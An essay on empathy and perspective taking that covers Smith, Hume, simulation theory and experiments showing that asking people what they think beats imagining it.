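# Imagining the Effect of One's Actions on Others as a Route to Empathy

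## What it means to imagine another's suffering

Empathy is a loose name for understanding, sharing or responding to what another person feels. Parents and teachers often try to produce it by telling children to imagine, before they do something to someone, how it will feel to that person. Philosophers have studied this kind of imagining since the eighteenth century. Psychologists took it up in the twentieth to find out both how people know one another's minds and why they care for one another.

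Suppose a man on a night train notices a wallet in the open bag of a woman asleep across the aisle. Nobody else is in the carriage, and he could use the money. As he reaches for the wallet, he pictures himself waking at the last stop to find his own gone and no way to get home, and he leaves hers where it is.

"Empathy" is a natural but vague explanation for why the man stopped short of taking the sleeping woman's wallet. Four different things may have happened. He imagined what it would be like for her to wake up without it, felt a little of the dismay she would feel, came to care about her, and left the wallet alone because he cared. In a decent person these tend to occur together, but any of them can happen without the next. He could have understood her predicament without sharing any of her dismay, and taken the money. He could have felt slightly sick and taken it anyway. He could even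 have cared about her and decided that his own need was greater. He may also have stopped for a reason unrelated to empathy, such as hearing the guard coming.

### Four states under one name

Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks, wants or feels, whether or not one feels anything oneself. The man on the train has it if he knows that the woman would wake up frightened and stranded. Fabi, Weber and Leuthold (2019), in *Empathic concern and personal distress depend on situational but not dispositional factors*, describe it as putting oneself in the other person's shoes, which takes deliberate effort. Many researchers use the term more widely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, it often covers any knowledge of another person's state, however it was acquired, and may be misleading for that reason. In this wider sense, someone has cognitive empathy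 if they hear that an acquaintance has depression and conclude from general knowledge of the illness that she must be sad. Likewise, the man on the train need not imagine anything if he knows that people hate losing their wallets. Imagining is therefore one of several routes to cognitive empathy, and anyone who recommends it should be able to explain what it adds to inference.

Affective empathy is feeling something like what another person feels because that person feels it. This excludes emotional contagion, in which a feeling spreads from person to person even if nobody notices where it came from, as when one newborn cries at the sound of another crying. The man has to be aware that his dismay is on the woman's account, and it has to be about the same thing as hers. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a parent who is happy because their child is happy is not yet empathising;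 the parent would have to be happy about whatever the child is happy about. The feeling also has to fit the other person's. In an example close to the one on the train, *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)* says that someone who reacts very cheerfully to a friend who is upset at having lost all their money would hardly count as empathising. The psychologist Stotland's 1969 definition did not require this fit. It counted as empathy any emotional reaction to the perception that another person is having, or is about to have, an emotion, so it would have included a thief who relished the thought of the woman's panic.

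The definitions do not quite fit this case. The woman is asleep, so she feels no dismay, and she never will if the man leaves the wallet alone. Some researchers require the two people to be in very similar states, and on their view he has nothing to share. The psychologist Martin Hoffman requires only that a person's feelings suit the other person's situation better than their own. His definition covers the sadness of an adult who watches a child play happily and knows, as the child does not, that the child is seriously ill. Even this definition has to be stretched to include the man, since the child is already ill and nothing has happened to the woman yet. The same is true for anyone who imagines the effect of an act before doing it, because the imagining, if it works, will prevent the feeling they imagine. It still seems reasonable to count this as affective empathy, as long as it is clear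 that the man shares what the woman would feel if he acted.

Empathic concern is an emotion, such as compassion, directed at another person's welfare. The social psychologist Daniel Batson, who did much to establish the term, defines it in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) as "other-oriented emotion felt for someone in need." He distinguishes feeling for someone from feeling as they feel, and points out that one can be concerned for an unconscious accident victim who feels nothing.

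One of Batson's experiments also suggests that concern doesn't depend on seeing oneself in the other person. He and his colleagues had undergraduate women read an article about a volunteer who helped Kayla with rehabilitation after a badly broken leg. Kayla was a 20-year-old student in one version and a 3-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy in the others. The readers rated the student as most like themselves but felt the least concern for her (4.25 on a seven-point scale, against 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy). Batson takes this as a sign that concern for strangers grows out of parental care. The scores are weaker support for that, since the adult dog drew more concern than the puppy, but they count against the idea that people simply feel for themselves in the other.

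The primatologist Frans de Waal disagreed in a reply to the essay. He thinks that the other's situation becomes partly one's own, and that empathy is almost always directed at self and other at once. The disagreement is partly about words, because de Waal uses "empathy" for the shared feeling and, as Batson reads him, "sympathy" for the concern. But they also disagree on substance, since as Batson understands de Waal's model, nobody feels for another person without first feeling as that person does, and Batson doubts this. The example of the accident victim does not quite settle the question, because a defender of de Waal could answer that the onlooker responds to what such injuries would feel like to someone awake.

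Personal distress is discomfort at another's suffering that makes a person seek their own relief. Here the man feels queasy when he pictures the last stop, and he wants the queasiness to go away. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* reads the parable of the Good Samaritan in a similar way. A priest and a Levite come upon a traveller whom thieves have beaten and left for dead. On this reading, they feel his suffering, but it overwhelms them and they cross the road to get away from it, whereas the Samaritan's distress turns into sympathy and he stops to help. The parable gives no motive for the two who pass by, so it illustrates the distinction but does not support it. On the train, concern and distress would both lead the man to leave the wallet, since doing so spares the woman and relieves his queasiness. If somebody else had already taken it, concern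 would lead him to wake her, while distress might lead him to change carriages.

Researchers usually tell concern from distress by asking people how well certain adjectives describe their feelings. Fabi and colleagues' words for concern include "warm", "tender" and "compassionate", and their words for distress include "alarmed", "upset" and "grieved". They showed 58 students photographs of people who seemed to be grieving or to have strong chest pain, with short descriptions that drew attention to the other person's plight. Grief produced more concern, and chest pain produced more distress. But a person who is upset purely on someone else's behalf would also choose "upset", so a high distress score may partly reflect affective empathy. Definitions of personal distress also differ on how closely it is tied to the other person's feelings. Fabi and colleagues describe it as similar to the sufferer's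 state, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as reflecting only the observer's own outlook.

These states often occur together. At the funeral of a friend's child, one may catch the sadness in the room, imagine how the family feels, feel sorry for them, and be annoyed at having to leave pressing business to attend. But the states can also occur separately. *Individual differences in emotion regulation moderate the associations between empathy and affective distress* cites a study in which Kanske and colleagues measured shared feeling and the understanding of other minds at the same time, and found evidence that the two are independent in behaviour and in the brain.

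The word "empathy" is much newer than the subject. Its entry into English is usually dated to 1909, when the Cornell psychologist Edward Titchener offered it as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". *Empathy in Translation* (Lanzoni, 2012) also credits James Ward at Cambridge. *Empathy's Translations*, a later chapter by Lanzoni (2017), cites an appearance in the journal *Mind* in October 1908 and an unrelated one in 1895, when a reviewer used the word for a quantity of energy in the brain. In his laboratory, Titchener used "empathy" to mean the projection of imagined bodily movement and feeling into an object, an idea from German aesthetics that differs from the word's current meaning.

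In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Adam Smith had only the word "sympathy". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume alone used it in at least four senses: the communication of feeling from one person to another, contagion, the power of suggestion and, eventually, benevolence. He defined the basic process as "the conversion of an idea into an impression by the force of imagination". On the train, the man's thought of the woman's dismay would turn into a fainter dismay of his own. Smith tied sympathy more closely to imagining oneself in the other's situation.

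### Three meanings of "only simulates"

People sometimes object that an agent "only simulates" another's suffering and so has no real empathy. The objection can mean three things.

The man on the train simulates in the sense that he imagines a loss he does not undergo. Philosophers of mind use "simulation" to mean using one's own mind to reproduce what another person would think or feel, by pretending to be in their circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, Robert Gordon, who helped found the modern theory in 1986, traces the idea back to Hume's and Smith's sympathy. On one definition in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, a simulated mental state must itself be a mental state and must resemble another mental state in significant respects. If that is right, saying that the man "only" simulates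 diminishes his response very little. He has lost nothing, but his picturing and wincing are real mental events. Nobody undergoes another person's pain, so if this kind of simulation disqualified him, it would disqualify everyone. It is harder to say how closely his imagined dismay must resemble hers.

To simulate can also mean to pretend, showing the outward signs of empathy without feeling it. Suppose the man takes the wallet after all, and when the woman wakes he frowns, lowers his voice and helps her look for it under the seats. He may understand what she feels, because he could hardly comfort her convincingly otherwise, but he lacks concern for her. De Waal made the same point about the financier Bernard Madoff, whom he classed as a psychopath. He said Madoff could put himself in other people's shoes and used his understanding of what they wanted to exploit them, but de Waal would not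 call him empathic. A clerk who reads "we are so sorry for your loss" off a card may not even know what the customer has lost.

The remaining sense is the one in which a forecaster simulates a storm. An insurer could write a program that takes the age, income and whereabouts of someone who has lost a wallet and predicts how upset that person will be. The predictions could be excellent even if nothing in the program resembled being upset, just as a computer can simulate a storm without getting wet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a general view of this kind, which the philosopher John Searle called "weak AI". On this view, computers only simulate thought, and they are useful for studying the mind in the same way they are useful for studying the weather. On the opposing view, "strong AI", a computer with the right program literally understands.

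An agent that only simulates suffering may therefore be empathic in one sense and not in another. The man who imagines the loss has cognitive empathy if he understands the woman correctly, and he may have the other kinds too. The man who comforts her while he has her wallet in his pocket has no concern for her, whichever other kinds of empathy he has. People will disagree about whether the insurer's program has even cognitive empathy, depending on whether they think that means getting the answer right or being in a certain state of mind.

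### The two questions

Two questions about imagined suffering should be kept separate. The first is whether imagining another person's position gives the empathic understanding that moral action needs. The second is whether an agent that only simulates another's suffering is empathic in whatever sense moral action is said to need. Batson makes a similar distinction in psychology. In *1909*, an essay on the arrival of the word "empathy" in English, Greiner quotes Batson's observation that people use the word to answer two quite different questions. Greiner glosses these as how anyone knows what others think and feel, and what moves people to respond.

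Even if imagining gives the man on the train all the understanding he needs, he also brings to it feelings that a vivid picture can stir and presumably some regard for strangers. Without those, the same understanding can serve other ends. A more practised thief could picture the woman waking up in as much detail as the man did, realise that she will not miss the wallet before the last stop, and get off one stop earlier. Batson notes that a chess player or a negotiator may imagine an opponent's position in order to thwart the opponent. People also imagine themselves in someone's place, decide that they would have coped better, and think less of the person for it.

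Answering yes to the first question therefore leaves the second open. If moral action needs only understanding from empathy, the practised thief has the relevant empathy and goes wrong for some other reason, perhaps a lack of principle. If the relevant empathy includes concern, he never had it, however well he imagined. Philosophers can condemn the thief and still disagree about whether complete understanding brings concern with it. Those who believe that fully grasping someone's dismay involves some wish to prevent it will conclude that his understanding was incomplete, while those who believe that concern has a separate source can allow that he got every detail right.

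## How changing places in imagination works

### Smith and Hume on sympathy

Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), started from the fact that nobody directly experiences what another person feels. His example is a brother on the rack. Someone who is comfortable can't perceive what he is suffering just by watching him. They can form an idea of it only by imagining themselves on the rack, and even then they can draw only on their own sensations. When they picture the torment as their own, they begin to tremble at it. Their feeling is weaker than his but not altogether unlike it, and it grows stronger as the picture becomes more vivid. The same act of imagination gives them cognitive empathy and then affective empathy.

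Smith thought everyday observation supported this. People who see a blow about to land on someone's leg pull back their own, and a crowd watching a dancer on a slack rope twists and sways as he does. Some people who see a beggar's sores itch in the same part of their own body. These reactions suggest that watching someone can cause a similar movement or sensation in the watcher, but a flinch is so quick that it may not involve imagining oneself in the other person's place.

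In Hume's account, as Sayre-McCord explains it in *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment*, an observer gets an idea of another person's feeling from their face and voice. The idea turns into the feeling by drawing liveliness from the observer's constant awareness of their own self. More liveliness carries over when the other person resembles the observer, is nearby or is causally connected with them. Hume used this to explain why people sometimes enjoy the contrast between their own luck and another's misfortune. Someone on land may feel safer for seeing a ship in trouble far out at sea, but if the ship comes close enough for them to see the faces and hear the cries, compassion takes over. To explain how the idea becomes the feeling, Hume needs the premise that the idea of an experience is just a fainter version of the experience. Sayre-McCord finds this premise implausible,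 though it may still be true that the thought of someone's pain is often painful.

Smith thought that sympathy comes more from the situation than from the sight of the emotion. Onlookers who see a furious man side with the people he is threatening until they know what provoked him. Even loud grief mostly makes people want to ask what has happened, and they feel little for the mourner until they know. Smith agreed that a smiling face is cheering, but he thought this was because it suggests that something good has happened. The man on the train also has to start from the situation, because the woman is asleep and shows no dismay.

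Starting from the situation can lead the spectator to feel something that the other person does not. Smith describes a man who has lost his reason and laughs and sings, unaware that anything is wrong. Onlookers feel anguish, which they cannot have caught from him. According to Smith, they feel it because they consider what they would feel if they were in his state but could still view it with their present reason, which he admits is perhaps impossible. A mother listening to her sick baby adds her own fears about the illness to the baby's helplessness, while the baby feels only the discomfort of the moment. (Smith says that this discomfort can never be great because the baby cannot dread the future, but an inability to dread the future would hardly spare it pain.) People also pity the dead for lying in a cold grave, cut off from sunlight and company, although none of this troubles the dead.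 According to Smith, the living imagine their own souls inside the dead bodies and consider how they would feel there.

In each case the spectator changes places just as Smith describes but ends up with a feeling the other person lacks, so the exercise is not a reliable way to find out what someone feels. It may still be a good way to see how bad someone's situation is. The spectator's anguish does not match the mood of the man who laughs and sings, but most people would think it a better response to his condition than joining in. Hume's process would seem to give the spectator the man's merriment, although Sayre-McCord notes that Hume, like Smith, allowed for sympathy with a feeling the other person is only imagined to have.

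### Simulation as a procedure

Simulation theorists have turned the idea of changing places into a procedure. Suppose the man on the train wants to know what the woman would do if she woke at the last stop without her wallet. He pretends to believe, as she would, that her wallet is gone and there are no more trains, and pretends to want to get home. He then lets his own decision-making work on these pretended beliefs and desires as it would on real ones, and reaches a decision, say to look for the guard. He doesn't act on it, because it is only pretended, and simulation theorists therefore say that his decision-making has run "off-line". Instead, he ascribes the decision to her. If he wants to know what she would feel, he lets his own emotions respond to the same pretended circumstances.

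The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts simulation theory with the "theory-theory", on which people understand one another by applying general principles, usually without being aware of it. One such principle is that people who want something and believe that a certain act will get it for them will, other things being equal, decide to do it. Simulation theorists reply that anyone who can make decisions can use the same ability to work out other people's, so storing a theory of decisions as well would be wasteful. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the theory-theory to using aerodynamics to calculate how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather, and simulation to testing a model of the aeroplane, with one's own mind serving as the model.

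Some evidence that people reuse their own emotions in this way comes from Huntington's disease, which can damage the brain mechanism that produces disgust. Patients who have trouble feeling disgust also have trouble recognising it in other people's faces, even though they can see the faces properly and know what disgust is. They can still recognise disgust from other things they see, which is why the philosopher Luca Barlassina thinks people use both simulation and theory. Recognising an expression is also quick and automatic, more like the flinch than the deliberate imagining that parents ask of children. The encyclopedia treats these as two types of simulation, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

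The most common problem with deliberate simulation is that people's own beliefs and tastes influence how they imagine someone else's view. Simulation theorists think that people begin by assuming that others see things as they do, and adjust only when they notice a difference. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, somebody wants to predict how an acquaintance will vote. They imagine being in the polling booth, find the choice obvious and conclude that the acquaintance will make it too. To do better, they would have to recall what the acquaintance has said, and perhaps how she dresses or what she eats, and use these details to imagine her outlook, as an actor does with a part. They would also have to set aside their own preferences, which takes effort. People often fail at this, for instance when they assume that others know what they know. Simulation theorists cite these egocentric errors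 as evidence for their theory, because it explains why people err towards their own views. But the errors are also a reason to be cautious about recommending deliberate simulation to anyone who wants to understand somebody different from themselves.

Some things also cannot be simulated, however careful one is. Jane Heal, who founded the modern theory alongside Gordon, thinks that simulation works only where one state of mind follows intelligibly from another. If someone wants sushi and believes that a certain restaurant will take their order, one can pretend to want and believe the same and find oneself deciding to phone. If they have swallowed a drug, pretending to have swallowed it doesn't reveal its effects, and one needs to know what such drugs do. Smith's man who has lost his reason may be a similar case, since his laughter may not follow from anything an onlooker could pretend to believe.

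### Being there oneself, or being the other person

The instruction to imagine another person's suffering can mean two things. In imagine-self, one imagines how one would feel in the other person's situation. In imagine-other, one imagines how that person feels in it. Psychologists have compared the effects of the two instructions in experiments, but the instructions also differ in how much one needs to know about the other person. The man on the train imagined himself waking up stranded. To imagine the woman waking up, he would have to consider things about her that he may not know. If her sister is meeting her at the station, for example, she will be annoyed about the wallet but not stranded.

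Simulation theorists also disagree about what happens when someone simulates another person. Alvin Goldman divides the process into three stages. First one runs the simulation, then one looks inward and recognises the result as, say, disgust, and then one judges that the other person is disgusted. The simulator remains themselves throughout. Gordon objects that there is another way to do it. In his example, one can imagine being in Mr Tees's situation, but one can also imagine being Mr Tees, so that within the imagining "I" refers to him, much as an actor becomes a character. On Gordon's view, someone who has done this is already representing Mr Tees's state of mind and doesn't need to transfer a state of their own to him. To find out whether Mr Tees believes something, they ask, still in character, whether it is true, and answer from his point of view.

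The encyclopedia describes difficulties with both views. If people understood others by first looking inward, as Goldman holds, some people should know their own minds but be unable to read anyone else's. The philosopher Peter Carruthers says that no such cases exist. He also argues, against Gordon, that asking whether something is true may reveal what Mr Tees believes, but hardly what he intends or fears. Other critics say that having a feeling in character differs from judging that Mr Tees has it. Gordon replies that understanding someone often doesn't require such a judgement. The criticism seems stronger for affective empathy, because the person who empathises has to be aware that the feeling is on the other's account, and an actor completely lost in a part would lack that awareness.

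The two distinctions do not line up exactly. Goldman's simulator can pretend to have the other person's tastes, and so imagine how that person would feel, without imagining being them. One can also think about how someone feels entirely from the outside. Gordon's later *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World* distinguishes projecting oneself onto other people, which treats them as copies of oneself, from projecting oneself into their perspective. In his account, simulation starts with the first kind of imagining, and corrections bring it closer to the second, for example when the other person does something unexpected.

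Smith's book contains both kinds of imagining. In the case of the rack, the spectator seems to imagine enduring the torture himself. But near the end, Smith says that when he condoles with a father who has lost his only son, he considers what he would suffer if he were really the father, not what he would suffer if he, with his own character and profession, had a son who died. He therefore changes "persons and characters" as well as circumstances. Sayre-McCord reads the passage as describing one of several ways in which Smith thought people could change places. Gordon had earlier accused Smith of conflating two of them, a charge that Nanay tries to soften in *Adam Smith's concept of sympathy and its contemporary interpretations*. Nanay borrows an argument from David Velleman, who holds that to imagine being Napoleon is just to imagine being in a Napoleonic situation, seeing the field of Austerlitz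 and hearing the cannon. If that is right, the difference between being in the father's place and being the father depends on how much of the father's mind one counts as part of his situation.

For most practical purposes, the difference between imagining oneself in another person's place and imagining being that person seems to be a matter of degree. Someone trying to understand a bereaved father can imagine losing a son, then add that the father is a widower, had quarrelled with the boy and expects to meet him again in heaven. None of these details by itself turns imagining oneself into imagining being the father.

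### Whether Smith was a simulation theorist

Nanay mainly argues that philosophers have been wrong to treat Smith as an early simulation theorist. He sorts Smith's examples by how much of the other person's mind the spectator has to take on. The spectator must take on the grieving father's outlook, but must leave out the outlook of the dead and of the man who has lost his reason. In the example of the sores, the beggar's outlook makes no difference. Nanay thinks the examples share only a quick, almost automatic imagining of oneself in a situation, and that the resulting feeling need not match anything in the other person. Simulation and empathy both require some match, so he concludes that Smith was describing something more basic than either.

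Smith wrote that people can form no idea of others' feelings except by imagining what they themselves would feel. Nanay answers that the only available method may still be a bad one. James Otteson, whom Nanay criticises, thinks that sympathy in Smith's most important sense requires two people's feelings to correspond. Someone who agreed with Otteson could dismiss pity for the dead, which Smith called "illusive", much as they would a false belief. Nanay replies that sympathy, unlike belief, cannot be correct or incorrect. He adds that Smith let people's sense of an act's merit rest on illusive sympathy, and said explicitly that the sense of merit required no actual correspondence of feeling.

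Some of the examples support Nanay better than others. Simulation theorists also expect people to make egocentric errors, so the fact that imagination can mislead does not distinguish Smith from them. The case of the man who laughs and sings is better evidence. The onlookers can see that he is cheerful and do not ascribe their anguish to him, so the last step of the simulation never takes place. The case of the dead fits Nanay's view less well. Smith writes that the fancy "naturally ascribes" an endless melancholy to their condition, and he calls this an illusion. That sounds like a completed simulation with a wrong result. Nanay could say that only the ascription is mistaken and that the pity is neither right nor wrong, but Smith does not separate the two so clearly.

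### Cherry pie and the show poodle

In *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues against deciding how to treat people by asking how one would want to be treated in their situation. He gives the example of a host who loves cherry pie and is planning a party for a guest who loathes it and would much prefer chocolate cake. If the host asks what she would want at her own party, she will serve pie. She can correct this by imagining that she has the guest's tastes too, but she would first have to know that the guest prefers chocolate cake, and then she could serve it without imagining anything.

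Schwitzgebel thinks the repair also makes the exercise harder than it needs to be. The host has to imagine having different desires and then work out what she would want. He cites Hoffman's view that children begin to do this only between about six and nine. She also has to decide which of her other beliefs, emotions and traits to exchange for the guest's and which to keep. She wouldn't have to decide this if she simply gave people the dessert they prefer.

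Simulation theorists can admit that Schwitzgebel is right about the pie. In a similar case in the encyclopedia, somebody who knows that Little Jimmy is happy every time he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, can conclude without simulating him that he is happy. But rules like this have exceptions. Jimmy may not be happy if the friend beside him has just lost a dollar, and the encyclopedia suggests that people notice such exceptions by putting themselves in his situation. Similarly, the guest may not want chocolate cake on the day a doctor tells her that she has diabetes. Schwitzgebel could rightly answer that his rule, to serve what the guest prefers, still holds. But the host no longer knows what the guest prefers, and the detour through imagination was needless only for a host who did. The host might notice the problem by imagining the guest's day, or she could call and ask.

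Gordon adds that much of what people take to be general knowledge about others may come from projection. He is confident that people tend to avoid stepping in puddles, but he doubts that he learned this by watching them. He thinks he more likely projected his own dislike of getting wet. He has no rule for predicting whether a sprinter in a hundred-metre race would run round a puddle or through it, so he imagines wanting both to win and to stay dry. His answer depends on details such as whether it is only a practice run.

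If this is right, Schwitzgebel's direct route sometimes passes through oneself. But the explanation fits the puddle example better than the pie example, because hardly anyone likes wet feet, whereas the host knows her guest's tastes because the guest told her or left the pie on her plate. Gordon is also only guessing where his belief about puddles came from, as he more or less admits. And his chapter is about unconscious processes in the brain, which he thinks save effort by starting from one's own outlook and correcting it. That does not show that deliberately imagining oneself in someone's place saves effort.

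Schwitzgebel's other example is a prize-winning show poodle. He thinks there may be no fact about what treat a person would want if they were the poodle, because the supposition is too remote and doesn't specify how much of the person would remain in the dog. It would be better to find out what such dogs tend to like.

A simulation theorist can reply that the question was always about what the poodle wants. Engineers test a model aeroplane to learn what the real one will do, and they don't need a further fact about what the model would do if it were a real aeroplane. Likewise, someone can imagine being the poodle to guess what it wants, then check the guess by offering it a biscuit. There is a fact about whether the poodle eats the biscuit, even if there is none about what "you" would want. This seems to me a good answer to the claim that there is nothing to discover, but it means giving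 up the literal question of what one would want oneself.

It also does not show that imagining would help with the poodle. Daniel Dennett raised a similar problem for simulation theory in general. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, he wrote, the answer depends entirely on what he knows about physics. According to the encyclopedia, Heal and Goldman granted the point about bridges but argued that people are similar enough to use their own minds as models of one another. A poodle is presumably somewhere between a bridge and a person. It gets hungry, as people do, so someone who imagines being hungry might realize that it wants a treat, but they would have to know about poodles to find out which treat.

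## How accurate the imagined other is

Suppose a man wants to sell the piano that he and his sister inherited from their mother, and he first rehearses the conversation in his head. He imagines that she says their mother loved the piano, he points out that neither of them plays, and she gives in. This is an imagined interaction, in which a person imagines doing something that affects someone else and then imagines the response. When he actually speaks to his sister, she may tell him that she has promised the piano to her daughter. The sister he imagined could not have corrected him, because he made up everything she said, including her agreement, and he didn't know about the promise.

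One reply is that people often know more than they notice. While imagining his sister's reaction, the man may remember that his niece started piano lessons last autumn and that his sister still pays a tuner. He already knew both facts but had not connected them with the sale. Remembering them helps, but imagining can only draw on what he already believes, and false beliefs come to mind as easily as true ones. If he wrongly thinks his sister is short of money, he will imagine her being relieved, and her relief will seem as convincing as anything else he imagines. Whether imagining helps overall depends on whether the beliefs it brings to mind are more accurate than the ones people would have used anyway, which psychologists can test.

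### Twenty-five experiments

Most people expect that imagining themselves in another person's place will help them understand that person. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) had 336 online workers each read about one of eight tests of understanding other people. The workers then guessed who would do better, people told to put themselves in the other person's shoes or people given no special instruction. About 68% expected the instruction to help, 16% expected it to hurt and 16% expected no difference.

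In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers. Some looked at photographs of faces or postures and decided whether each person was happy, sad, angry or afraid. Others saw only the area around a person's eyes and chose one of four words for what the person was thinking or feeling. In other tests, participants tried to tell genuine smiles from fake ones or lies from true answers. Participants given the perspective-taking instruction were asked to do their best to adopt the person's perspective, "putting yourself into the other person's shoes as if you were that person", and were reminded that this person might see things differently.

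Participants who read the instruction said they tried harder to take the other person's perspective, and they took longer to answer. They were also slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but this effect was not consistent. In one experiment with 20 smiles, perspective takers classified an average of 12.2 correctly, compared with 13.7 for the other participants. When the researchers repeated the experiment, perspective takers did better, by 14.1 to 12.4.

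These tests may have underestimated imagination, because the participants knew almost nothing about the people in the pictures. Eyal and colleagues therefore ran nine more experiments in which people predicted the answers of a romantic partner, or of a stranger they had just met. The questions covered such things as taste in films, jokes and art, and opinions on how much force the police should use. In one experiment, couples predicted how much their partners liked 37 activities, such as bowling and doing the dishes, on a seven-point scale. Those who imagined being their partner were off by 1.33 points on average, and those who used whatever strategy they liked were off by 1.13. In a similar earlier experiment, those who imagined being their partner had been slightly more accurate. The one encouraging result was that perspective takers predicted 6.0 of their partners' 21 opinions exactly,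 compared with 4.9 for the others, but this did not recur when the researchers used the same statements again. Across all 25 experiments, imagining the other person's perspective did not consistently improve accuracy, and on average it slightly reduced it.

*Perspective-taking increases emotionality and empathy but does not reduce harmful biases against American Indians* (2020) summarises these findings more favourably, as showing that perspective taking enables accurate inferences when people have the relevant knowledge. But the couples knew a lot about each other, and the instruction didn't reliably help them either.

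The experiments do not refute all of the ordinary advice, because their task already required everyone to work out what another person thought or felt. They compared people told to imagine the other person's perspective with people left to predict in their usual way. Neither group represents a man who would have sold the piano without a thought for his sister. Eyal and colleagues accept that perspective taking might lead a politician to consult what he already knows about citizens' attitudes when he would otherwise have ignored it, but they doubt that it would make his beliefs about those attitudes more accurate. A child who is about to snatch a toy is probably more like that politician than like the participants.

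The experiments also tested the effect of an instruction, which may differ from the effect of being good at perspective taking. *Measured but not induced perspective-taking predicts success in coalition Formation* (2025) reports that in bargaining, people who scored higher on perspective taking did better economically, but prompting people to take others' perspectives did not produce the same benefit. However, the outcome was economic success, not accuracy about other minds.

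### Why less egocentrism is not more accuracy

People who simulate others tend to assume that others think as they do, so we might expect them to become more accurate when they assume this less. Four of the experiments included a story about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes out. Her sister then moves it to a red one. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. They knew where the violin was and Vicki did not, so a high estimate for the red container was a sign of egocentrism. Perspective takers gave lower estimates for the red container, so the instruction shifted them away from their own point of view.

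This shift is bound to help in Vicki's case, because the story makes her belief differ from the participant's, but real people's views may also agree. Suppose a husband and wife agree about 16 of 20 yes-or-no statements. If he predicts that she will answer every one as he would, he gets 16 right. If he then reminds himself that she is a different person and changes five predictions without knowing where they differ, on average four changes will be mistakes and one will be an improvement, so his score will fall to 13. If they had agreed about only four statements, the same five blind changes would have raised his score from four to seven on average. In both cases he becomes less egocentric without learning anything about her.

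Eyal and colleagues think that earlier research often missed this because it studied people who were known to disagree, such as buyers and sellers or Republicans and Democrats. They cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which spouses would have predicted each other better if they had assumed complete agreement. In Eyal and colleagues' own later experiments, telling people to assume this made them much more egocentric but not significantly less accurate.

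### Asking instead of imagining

The final experiment compared imagining with conversation. Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted how the other would respond to 20 opinion statements, on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Some used whatever strategy they thought best. Others first spent about five minutes writing about a typical day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner. The rest spent five minutes asking their partners about all or half of the statements, then had to convert the verbal answers into numerical ratings.

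| What the predictor did | Average error, in scale points | Exactly right, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 |
| Wrote about the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 |

Conversation clearly helped. Perspective takers had significantly larger errors than people who used any strategy, although the difference in exact answers could have been chance. Predictors had little idea how well they had done. On average they thought they had got 13.7 statements right when they had got 6.2, and those who had asked were not reliably more confident than those who had only imagined. (In their discussion, Eyal and colleagues say that perspective taking increased confidence, but their tests show no reliable difference.)

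This is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because the people who asked had heard the answers. Eyal and colleagues compare them to students who ask a teacher for the answers before an exam. Those who discussed half the statements did no better than the control group on the other half. The researchers expected this because they had chosen statements on which one opinion reveals little about another. A conversation about why someone holds an opinion might have taught the partner more. Writing about a partner's day also seems an indirect way to find out what she thinks of the police.

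*The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021) repeated the part about asking with 160 pairs of friends, but without a group that only imagined. Predictors who had to ask were off by 0.86 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.35 for those who had no chance to talk. Another 80 had five minutes alone with their friend and could choose whether to ask. Of these, 24 asked nothing and only ten asked about every statement. Telling them that asking was the best method made no significant difference. One predictor read the statements aloud and answered them until the friend objected, "Hey, I have to answer that." Some seemed to regard asking as cheating.

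Asking did not always help in that paper's two other studies. When people predicted how happy a stranger would be with different divisions of money, the 12 of 46 who asked were no more accurate than the rest. Most people probably feel about the same when they get three euros and somebody else gets seven, so the predictors' own reactions were already a good guide.

*Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) reviews research with a more lifelike test. Someone watches a recording of their own conversation and reports what they were thinking at certain moments, and viewers try to guess those thoughts. Viewers rely more on what the person says than on expression or posture. Few interventions make them more accurate, though feedback may. The man with the piano gets no feedback when he only imagines his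 sister. *Through a Looking Glass Darkly* (Epley and Eyal, 2019) likewise concludes that perspective taking is likely to improve accuracy only in very specific circumstances, and that getting the other person's view directly works more widely.

### States and experiences one does not share

Someone who knows all the facts about another person's situation may still misjudge how it feels. The economist George Loewenstein calls one such error a hot-cold empathy gap. People in a "cold" state, who are fed, rested and calm, tend to underestimate the force of "hot" states such as hunger, pain and fear. In *Social Projection of Transient Drive States* (2003), Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water, and to say whether hunger or thirst would trouble the hikers more. About nine in ten of those who had just exercised said thirst, compared with about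 six in ten of those who hadn't started. This shows that the participants' own thirst affected what they imagined, but not which group was closer to the truth, because the researchers didn't ask any lost hikers.

The chapter *Changing Places* describes a "dual judgment" model, in which people first estimate how they would feel in another person's situation and then adjust for differences between themselves and that person. If the first estimate is wrong, knowing the other person well won't correct it.

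*Empathy Gaps for Social Pain* (Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald, 2011) reports five studies that looked for a similar gap, testing whether people misjudge how much rejection and exclusion hurt. According to Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain*, being excluded made people more sensitive to how unpleasant exclusion is, but not to how unpleasant other bad experiences are. The researchers thought this mattered for bullying, because outsiders who underestimate the pain may do too little about it.

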